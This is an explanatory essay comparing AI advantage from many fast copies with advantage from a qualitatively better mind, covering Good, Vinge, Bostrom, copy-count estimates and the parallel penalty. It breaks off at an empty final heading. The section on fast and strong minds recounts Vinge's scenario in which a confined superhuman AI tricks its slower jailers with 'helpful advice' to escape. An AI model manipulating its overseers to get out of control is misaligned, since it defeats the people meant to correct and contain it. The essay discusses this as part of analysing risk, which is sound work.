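# Many Copies or a Better Mind: Quantitative and Qualitative Superiority in Artificial Intelligence

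## The intelligence-explosion argument and two ways to surpass people

Artificial intelligence could surpass people in two different ways. Imagine a program that does research about as well as a top scientist. Its owner starts a million copies, which work through nights, weekends and holidays. No copy has an idea that a top scientist could not have had, but together they do far more thinking. Now imagine a single system that discovers something none of the copies would have discovered, however long they worked. Either would outdo any human research institute, but for different reasons, so what is true of the million copies may not be true of the single system.

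The million copies have *quantitative superiority*, meaning that they get more thinking done than people do because there are more of them, they work longer hours or they think faster, although no copy is more able than a person. The single system has *qualitative superiority*, meaning that it can do intellectual work that human-level minds could not do in practice, even with more time or more helpers. "Human-level" here describes AI that does the work in question about as well as a skilled person.

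The difference matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Much of what people hope and fear from advanced AI depends on this idea.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention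 people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

This argument concerns a better machine, and the number of machines plays no part in it. One exchange in the paper suggests that the omission was no accident. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine merely as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good partly agreed. He wrote that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical, but that if engineers could build one, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He proposed making the machine cleverer and did not mention making many ordinary ones.

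The paper does discuss large quantities, but within a single machine. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but still thought the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, because the brain is so parallel. He also cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, although he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. This guess about the machine's value does not show whether a million Keyneses could do its work.

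One weakness in the inference is that the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, while people mostly design complicated machines in teams. A machine could outperform every individual engineer but still fall short of a company of engineers, and so not yet outpace the process that produced it. "Far surpass" may be meant to cover this gap, but the paper does not specify how far. Recent writers tend to set a higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, informally describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans. A system could meet that standard either as one extraordinary mind or as a better and bigger organization.

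### Fast minds and strong minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two possible meanings of "smarter than human" while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He argued that if you were confined to your house, with only limited contact with jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", in which a mind has no ability its jailers lack but has more time to think.

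Vinge thought strong superhumanity would have to involve more than extra speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

The dog example makes it intuitively plausible, but does not prove, that speed cannot supply an ability that is missing altogether. Whether people lack anything in the way that dogs lack human insight is disputed, because a person with a thousand years to spare could write things down, learn new methods and build instruments, while a dog could not.

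Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak form, and that the best guesses about the world afterwards would come from thinking about the strong form. Yet his case for rapid change relies a good deal on speed. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads, and that machines running such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. The jailbreak also requires only the weak form. Part of his case for alarm would therefore hold even if strong superhumanity were impossible.

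In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) likewise distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and asked what it could even mean for intelligence to explode.

### Bostrom's three forms

The most widely used classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions.

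A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's example is an emulation, a software reproduction of a human brain. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running a million times faster than the original brain would complete a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (about 900 years, for an eight-hour day). To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet.

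A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. The nearest thing to it at present is a large company. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which is far beyond any one person, as long as the work can be divided into pieces that individual people can do in parallel. Bostrom does not count today's corporations as collective superintelligences, because the definition compares a system with the best that existed in the early twenty-first century, when he was writing. That standard does not rise as human institutions improve.

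A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". On its own, this definition is circular. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, offers a more usable description of a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't in practice, but that need not be better or faster at the things humans can do. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals, and to the one between people who have a particular cognitive capability and people who lack it.

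Speed and collective superintelligence are both forms of quantitative superiority, while quality superintelligence is the qualitative kind. The guide compares them to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The first two increase the amount of baking without changing the cakes themselves.

The distinction fits Bostrom's forms closely but not perfectly. Bostrom defines the forms as extremes, using words like "vastly" and "much", whereas a system has quantitative superiority as soon as it gets more thinking done than people do. Working longer hours is a quantitative advantage, but Bostrom has no separate form for it. The collective form is harder to classify because it is defined only by how well the whole performs. A collective might do something that no human-level mind could do with any number of ordinary helpers, perhaps because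 its members exchange thoughts in a way that people cannot. The whole would then have qualitative superiority even though no member did.

Bostrom also claimed that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", because each suits different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time create the others. Fast or numerous minds could eventually build a better one, and a better mind could find ways to run faster and make copies of itself. If he is right, the choice between a million copies and one superior mind is partly about which comes first and how long the other takes to follow. His claim doesn't include an estimate of that delay, which might be a month or a century.

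Bostrom's earlier essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, also leaves this question open. He called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If it is, both more brain power and better brain power would speed up that development, but we still would not know which would speed it up more.

### What a copy is and what it costs

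Good and Bowden both assumed that every thinking machine would be expensive equipment. Simulating a whole person might have cost a hundred billion dollars at Good's estimate of ten dollars per artificial neuron, and a second machine would have cost about as much as the first. A second copy of an AI model costs much less than the first because of how developers make these models.

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training sets the parameters. The developer's computers feed the network an enormous amount of text, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Later stages adjust them in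 a similar way, using rewards for solving problems. *Training compute* is the computing power used for all of this. After training, everything the model has learned is stored in a file.

Copying that file, like copying any file, is nearly free. Each new scientist, by contrast, has to start from the beginning and needs twenty years or more of schooling.

Running the model takes computing power, called *inference compute*. To produce each token, the chips must hold the parameters in memory and perform, by a common rule of thumb, about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. A long piece of reasoning may take many thousands of tokens. An operator can load the parameters once onto a group of chips and use them for many tasks at once, which reduces the resources each task needs but does not eliminate them.

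A *copy* here is one running instance of a trained model. All copies share the same learned parameters, but the operator can give each a different task and different documents to read, so a thousand copies can work on a thousand tasks at once. The model has to be trained only once, and running a thousand copies takes very roughly a thousand times the inference compute of running one. The cost of that compute and the supply of chips limit how many copies can run.

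The cost of running AI models has been falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, and that the algorithms that run models improve about 3 times a year, a conservative figure. Multiplied together and rounded down, these improvements make the same work at least four times cheaper each year. If the trend held, a job that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. They note that this might help less than it sounds, since more advanced models may need much more computing power to run, and a large share of useful work may require those models.

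So Bowden's objection looks weaker than it did in 1962. A machine that equals a very good researcher is a poor bargain at a hundred billion dollars apiece, but it may be an excellent one if a second copy costs only the electricity and chip time.

### Real systems mix the forms

Purely quantitative or purely qualitative superiority is rare outside thought experiments. Genewein and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system in which several AI agents take part in tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing medicines. The quality of the winning hypothesis depends on how many agents there are, how long each of them reasons, and how able the underlying model is. Vinge expected a similar mix in a strongly superhuman intelligence, which he guessed would probably be a society of components, some of them very competent.

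The forms mix partly because a developer can use computing power for any of them. The same chips can run more copies, let each copy reason for longer before it answers, or train a more able model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they expect it to support all of these uses together. Their four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence are larger models, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. They stress that developers may pursue several at once.

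A quantitative advantage can also become a qualitative one, because extra inference compute spent on a model of fixed ability can help produce a more able model. A developer can have many copies of today's model reason at length about hard problems, keep the best results, and train the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly already happening. Formal models of an intelligence explosion are attempts to describe this general kind of feedback.

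For an actual system, it is usually more useful to ask how much each of Bostrom's forms contributes than which form the system has. In principle, one can measure these contributions. If the number of copies or the time each has to think changes while the model stays the same, any difference in the results comes from quantity. If a more able model is swapped in while the number of copies and the thinking time stay the same, the difference comes from the model.

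## How many copies could run at once

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training a model already has enough chips to run many copies at once.

### From a training run to a workforce

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations over 100 days. There are about 8.6 million seconds in 100 days, so the developer's chips perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token. At two operations per parameter, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second uses 2 × 10^12 operations a second. The same chips could therefore run about 6 million copies.

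The number is so large because training fits a huge amount of reading into a short time. By the usual rule of thumb, training on one token takes about six operations per parameter, which covers both making a prediction and calculating how to adjust the parameters. At that rate, 10^26 operations cover about 170 trillion tokens of text. Someone reading 10 tokens a second, day and night, would need about 530,000 years to finish. Developers now spend much of their training compute on having the model attempt problems rather than read, but the number of copies depends only on the total number of operations.

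Six million is too high in practice, because chips run models less efficiently than they train them. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the parameters and the copy's working memory, which holds the results of processing the text so far. The chip spends much of its time waiting for this data. The research institute Epoch AI assumes in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) that chips running a model reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical maximum speed. If the chips in the example reached 40 percent when training the model and 10 percent when running it, the estimate would fall from 6 million copies to 1.5 million, and any time the chips spent idle would lower it further.

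Memory also limits how many copies can run at once. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) considers a hypothetical 2027 chip with about 18 terabytes of memory, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The parameters take up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for working memory, enough for 440 copies at 25 gigabytes each. This lets each copy refer back to about 20,000 tokens of text. If the copies needed to refer back to twice as much text, only half as many would fit.

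### Published counts

Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies could run in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training a model to do almost any intellectual task a remote worker can do would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. This total is in copy-years, but it is easy to misread as the number of copies running at once. If the computers had taken a year to train the model, they could run 300 million copies for the following year. If they had taken 100 days, they could run more than a billion copies for the following 100 days.

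Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started from prices instead. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), he noted that a dollar bought either about 33,000 tokens from a leading model or about an hour's use of an Nvidia A100 chip, so he treated one chip as producing 33,000 tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks about 6,000 tokens an hour. Each chip would then produce as much thought as five or six people, and tens of millions of chips in 2027 would produce as much as about 200 million people. He halved this figure to leave chips for experiments. He was counting workers as good as the best AI researchers.

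Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave a lower figure for the systems of their day. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years as models grew, because developers tend to train larger models on more text, so training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy.

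Dean's forecast supplies the computing figures for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. He forecasts that in early 2027 the leading company will devote 6 percent of its computing power to running AI researchers, enough for 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. By the end of that year, smaller and more efficient models would let the company run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

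Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and converted this output into a number of human workers in two ways. The first method assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output matches that of 80 million people. But this also assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thought. The second method uses software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR had timed people on. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that the models could do.

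01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives a more recent estimate for the whole world. It starts from 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 and assumes that 60 percent of them run models. Each group of eight chips produces 1,500 tokens a second, after an allowance for idle time. If each digital employee uses 100 tokens a second, the world can support about 6.8 million of them. Estimates based on the industry's revenue and on its electricity supply were about 8 million and 15 million.

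| Estimate | Computing power counted | Rate for one copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A future training run of 10^30 operations | 10^14 operations a second | About 300 million copy-years |
| Aschenbrenner | Half of tens of millions of chips in 2027 | 1.7 tokens a second | 100 million |
| Eth and Davidson | One frontier training run of early 2025 | About 10 words a second | Hundreds of thousands |
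| Dean | 6% of the leading company's computing power in early 2027 | 230 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | About 90 tokens a second over an eight-hour day (implied) | 7 million |
| 01.me | 60% of the world's AI chips in early 2026 | 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |

Much of the disagreement comes from how fast each worker is assumed to produce tokens. Dean's 300,000 copies produce as many tokens as about 40 million of Aschenbrenner's workers. The close agreement between the last two rows is mostly a coincidence. Epoch AI divided the 24-hour output of one company's chips among people who work eight hours a day. 01.me used the whole world's chips but assumed that the employees work a 40-hour week. If those chips also ran on nights and weekends, the same assumptions would give about 29 million employees.

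The counts also differ in whose chips they include. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), most of the world's AI computing power is in use outside the leading labs, so no single developer could put the world's whole digital workforce on one project. A developer also couldn't easily devote all its own chips to one. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises the question of where the next model would be trained if copies of the last one occupied the training chips. Its very rough guess is that labs use 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments. Copies working as AI researchers would have to displace one of these uses. Dean keeps their share at 6 percent because a larger share would leave too little computing power for their experiments.

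### How much thinking a task takes

A copy that writes as fast as a person thinks may still get much less done. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, tend to do better the longer they reason. The first systems to match top experts might therefore need to think for a very long time to do so. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which an AI takes thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

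If a copy needs *k* seconds to match one second of a person's thought, then *N* copies do the work of *N*/*k* people. With *k* at 3,000, ten million copies do the work of about 3,300 experts. Epoch AI put the total staff of the frontier labs in 2025 at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. A developer in this position would have automated its research without gaining much quantitative advantage over the people it already employed.

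For tasks that models can already do, the penalty appears to be much smaller. At Epoch AI's rate, a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on the hour-long software tasks. Epoch AI estimated that such a task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But these figures compare GPT-5 with skilled programmers, and the relevant comparison for an intelligence explosion is with leading researchers on problems that may take months.

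*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) reports that AI systems can often complete difficult tasks that would take the best human experts many months, and sometimes years, if the results are easy and cheap to check. The systems need large amounts of inference compute, but this still costs much less than the experts would. Research often lacks such a check, so it could require even more compute. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out that the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured. As far as I know, a large error in that number would invalidate every count above.

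A calculation in dollars gives similar reason for caution. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* starts from the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, or about $570,000 an hour. If spending triples each year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose that AI can by then match top human experts but costs $3,000 an hour, ten times as much as they do. The budget would pay for 5,000 copies at once. Since an AI can work about four times as many hours as a person, these would be equivalent to 20,000 experts, whereas earlier estimates ran to tens or hundreds of millions.

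Such a shortage might not last long, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The post estimates that costs fell about twentyfold a year between GPT-4 and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, an example its author chose because it was striking. Once AI speeds up the research, costs might fall fiftyfold a year, which would turn 20,000 expert equivalents into a million within a year.

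How quickly a thousandfold penalty would disappear depends heavily on which trend continues. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, so the ten doublings needed to make up a factor of a thousand would take about five years. 01.me uses a faster range of five to ten times a year, which would shorten this to between three and just over four years. At twentyfold a year, it would take just over two. If automated research cut the doubling time to a month or two, as Eth and Davidson think it might, it would take 10 to 20 months.

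But developers may not use these savings to run more copies. 01.me predicts that they will put efficiency gains into more capable models through 2027, keeping the price of a digital employee roughly constant. The post on fewer, smarter AIs argues that by the time a developer can afford millions of expert-level copies, the money that once bought a few thousand of them may buy a smaller number of substantially superhuman systems. A large workforce and superhuman systems could therefore arrive at nearly the same time.

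Any single count also leaves out large differences between tasks. The same copies may equal seven million workers in one kind of job, seventy million in another and none in a third. 01.me suggests that a digital employee can be 10 to 100 times as productive as a person who writes code or reports without AI, but no faster than a person at operating ordinary desktop software, where AI agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

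### What copying gives besides numbers

A workforce of copies would also differ from a human workforce of the same size. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses this difference in a 2025 essay about firms in which every worker and manager is an AI. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people think too much about how clever individual models will be and overlook the collective advantages of being digital. AIs, he writes, "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed". Distilling a model means training a smaller one to imitate it, and merging models means combining what they have learned separately.

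A firm that wants a thousand more workers could copy an AI instead of hiring. Aschenbrenner points out that it could teach and onboard one AI worker and then make replicas. This justifies spending more on teaching. Few firms would spend a million dollars teaching one employee a skill, but if a million copies use the skill, the teaching costs a dollar per copy.

The firm can also choose which worker to duplicate. Human ability varies widely, and the best person in a department can only do one job at a time. A developer can test many versions of a model and use the best one everywhere. Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a prolific researcher then at OpenAI. This would still be quantitative superiority, but the workforce would be very different from 100 million average researchers.

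An operator can duplicate a copy in the middle of a task. Everything the copy has read and worked out is in its working memory, which on Dean's assumptions is about 25 gigabytes. Once the operator has copied that data, ten copies can continue from the same point, each trying a different approach. A human team leader would have to brief ten colleagues first, and they would still miss things the leader had noticed but not mentioned.

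What copies learn afterwards is harder to share. Each copy adds to its own working memory, and the others gain nothing unless someone passes on its notes or trains the model on its experience. Epoch AI suggests that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and pool what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Current models have no robust and efficient way to learn skills specific to one company or job, so for now a firm can copy only as much of an AI worker's experience as fits in working memory.

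Copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, allows for some variety among them. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which could work separately or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned for particular tasks. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so these groups would strictly be different models, and each would need some extra training. He also imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", at one point giving it 50 million members. It would be superior in quality as well as number, because he supposes that every member is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

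## Working around the clock and thinking faster

Forecasts often multiply the number of copies by the hours they work and the speed at which they think, and report the result as a single number of "researchers". A million researchers at ordinary speed and a thousand who think a thousand times faster would give the same number, but they would be good at different things.

A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a copy that never stops works about 4.2 times as long as an employee. Over a year, it works about 4.8 times as long as an employee who works 46 weeks. Working longer hours does not change the copy's *serial speed*, which is how many steps of thought, each depending on the last, it completes per hour of clock time.

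A copy that thinks at human speed around the clock can complete as long a chain of reasoning in a week as one that thinks at 4.2 times human speed for a 40-hour work week. Adding a second copy may not lengthen the chain at all.

### What a 50-fold speed-up consists of

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists the parts of his speed estimate, which is unusual. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he considers a company whose AI has just taken over all of its AI research. He guesses that the company could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Multiplying the copies by their speed gives a million researchers, but he suggests picturing a million people who can merge in groups of 50 into one person who thinks 50 times faster.

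Greenblatt gets the figure of 50 by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the computing power spent on each step or switching to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down partly because he worries that he is overestimating. He is describing a future system, so we can use today's agents only to check whether the guesses are plausible.

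The factor of 3 for hours, equivalent to comparing a copy with someone who works a 56-hour week, looks cautious next to 4.2. But it still assumes that the copy does useful work the whole time, and agents left to themselves often don't. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, almost every agent spent most of its time in pauses it had set for itself, in one case for more than 40 hours in a row, and none earned anything. Pausing can be sensible for an agent waiting for replies to its emails, so the result may exaggerate the problem.

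*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a similar decline in an agent that was free to choose what to do. After a few hours it became less active and often fell into idle loops, even though its software summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long. The agent did better when it was restarted every hour and continued from notes it had just written.

Long runs also give mistakes more time to spread. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) points out that an early planning mistake may become apparent only after an agent has taken many irreversible actions. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each hour of making an uncaught mistake that ruins the work. Its chance of avoiding such a mistake is 85 percent over eight hours, but only 23 percent over 72 hours.

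Agents do much better with a definite goal and an automatic check. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,000 agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. They finished in 28.7 hours with almost no human involvement, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes another project, in which more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. A team of agents can evidently work through nights and weekends, although neither result shows how much of that time any one agent spent usefully.

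Much research still needs people to step in. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for October 2026. Without human intervention, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures had been 23 and 13 percent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the longer group had needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that gets stuck at night, when everyone who could help is asleep, gains little from being able to work then. For now, a factor of 3 seems reasonable for work that a computer can check and too high for much of the rest. If the March-to-October trend continues, the amount of work for which it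 is too high will shrink quickly.

Greenblatt's factor of 5 for direct speed has better support. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is largely because agents take fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. But the comparison is with skilled contractors who are new to each problem, and METR thinks that professionals who already know the work would be faster.

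On short problems, the advantage can be far greater than fivefold. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it has to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test, which includes many puzzles. An immediate answer takes seconds, so on such tasks the model is probably at least dozens of times faster than a person. The advantage may be smaller in hard research, because the first systems to match top experts may have to reason at great length.

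The factor of 2 for coordination is harder to judge. Within ten minutes, the lead Fermat agent had set up a shared database for assigning tasks, posting plans, exchanging notes and recording finished work. Later, its 999 helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for instructions. Few human teams of that size could organise themselves in ten minutes. In June 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* described a clumsier system, in which the lead agent had to wait for all its sub-agents to finish before it could continue.

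Good coordination gets a group's work done sooner, but it does not make any one copy think faster. Without the coordination factor, Greenblatt's product is 30.

Developers already mix strong and cheap models, which makes the last factor of 2 believable. The system The Decoder described used Claude Opus 4 as the leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. It beat Opus 4 working alone by 90 percent in Anthropic's tests, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so the result is weak evidence of how much time the smaller model saved.

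### Steps that depend on one another

If the work consists of many separate jobs, one worker who is 50 times faster can do them one after another and finish as quickly as 50 ordinary workers. If each step needs the result of the one before, the fast worker still finishes 50 times sooner than one ordinary worker, but 50 ordinary workers finish hardly any sooner than one. Apart from the cost and the effort of switching between jobs, a faster worker is therefore usually better than the same amount of thinking spread over more workers.

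METR relies on this difference when it decides what counts as a long task. Its typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

Some problems seem to be inherently serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change together according to a simple rule, with each state of the grid depending on the previous one. A thousand processors can divide up the cells, but for some rules nobody knows a way to reach the millionth state much faster than by going through the ones before it. The paper argues that many practical problems, including making decisions in sequence, are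 serial in the same sense.

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the broadest case for the importance of what he called "serial causal depth". He argued that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because of a series of discoveries that had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. He also observed that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, presumably because its most valuable future discoveries depended on ones it had yet to make. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested instead that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

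Yudkowsky also compared the serial depth of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, however many billions of neurons take part. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about a trillion remarks long. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 100 trillion operations in sequence in a day. Each operation is trivial compared with a remark, so the comparison shows how much room there is for faster thinking, but it doesn't show that an AI could think 100 trillion thoughts a day.

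People can't always tell beforehand how serial a task is. In June 2025, t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reported Anthropic's view that parallel agents were less suited to work in which all the steps depend on one another, as they often do in programming. A little over a year later, a thousand agents were writing an operating system together. Software still had these dependencies, so the agents must have become better at dividing the work around them.

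In the Fermat project, about 750 agents split the hardest part, a result called the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They could work on these at the same time because in Lean one agent can use a statement before another has proved it. This works well when the proof already exists and the task is to translate it into Lean. A mathematician looking for a new proof often can't write down the later steps until the earlier ones have succeeded or failed.

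### The parallel penalty

Economists describe the falling value of extra researchers with an exponent, the *parallel penalty*, written λ. If the number of researchers working side by side grows *N*-fold, their effective effort grows by a factor of *N*^λ. When λ is 1, there is no penalty and twice as many people do twice as much research. When λ is 0.6, they do only about 1.5 times as much. (Confusingly, a lower λ means a heavier penalty.)

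Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply this to AI research. They assume that progress in AI software depends on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and they give labour a weight, α, of 0.5. If the computing power stays the same, *N* times as many researchers who each think *s* times faster multiply the pace of progress by

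*N*^(αλ) × *s*^α.

The limited weight of labour reduces the exponents on both the speed and the number of researchers, but the number has the smaller exponent because the parallel penalty also applies to it.

In their example, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. With λ at 0.6, the exponent on the number of researchers is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Making the researchers 30 times faster speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two changes speed up progress by a factor of about 15.

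The total amount of thinking in this example rises 900-fold. The same formula would give a speed-up of 7.7 if the whole increase came from extra researchers at human speed, and 30 if it all came from faster thinking. With hiring alone, the company would need about 290 times as many researchers to match the effect of thinking 30 times faster.

These results depend heavily on the exponents, which are partly guesses. Davidson and Houlden consider values from 0.15 to 0.6 for the combined exponent on numbers, which means 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7. They also estimate the initial speed-up from AI researchers in several other ways, and settle on a median of 8, lower than the 15 in the worked example.

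The penalty may also be different for copies than for people. Yudkowsky thought human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade is worth much more than extra staff. One possible reason is that discovery is inherently serial, which would limit copies too. But he put more weight on the failings of human institutions, such as bureaucracy and older scientists who never accept a new idea. Copies might avoid some of these failings, which would bring λ closer to 1 and reduce the advantage of speed.

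Running a model faster can also cost more than running more copies of it. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that, according to Business Today, produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster at twice the usual price per token. At that speed, a copy in fast mode costs as much per hour as five ordinary copies. With λ at 0.6, five copies provide 2.6 times as much effective effort as one, which is about the same gain as the fast mode offers. The five copies are clearly better for work that divides easily, and the fast copy is clearly better for a single chain of reasoning.

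Greenblatt expects better software to increase the number of AI copies more than their speed. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could triple the number of copies but make them only 1.25 times as fast, while also improving their ability. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, the extra copies would raise the pace of research by 39 percent and the extra speed by 12 percent. Copies could therefore contribute more than speed because they are much easier to add, even though the same proportional increase in speed would help more.

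### Waiting for the world

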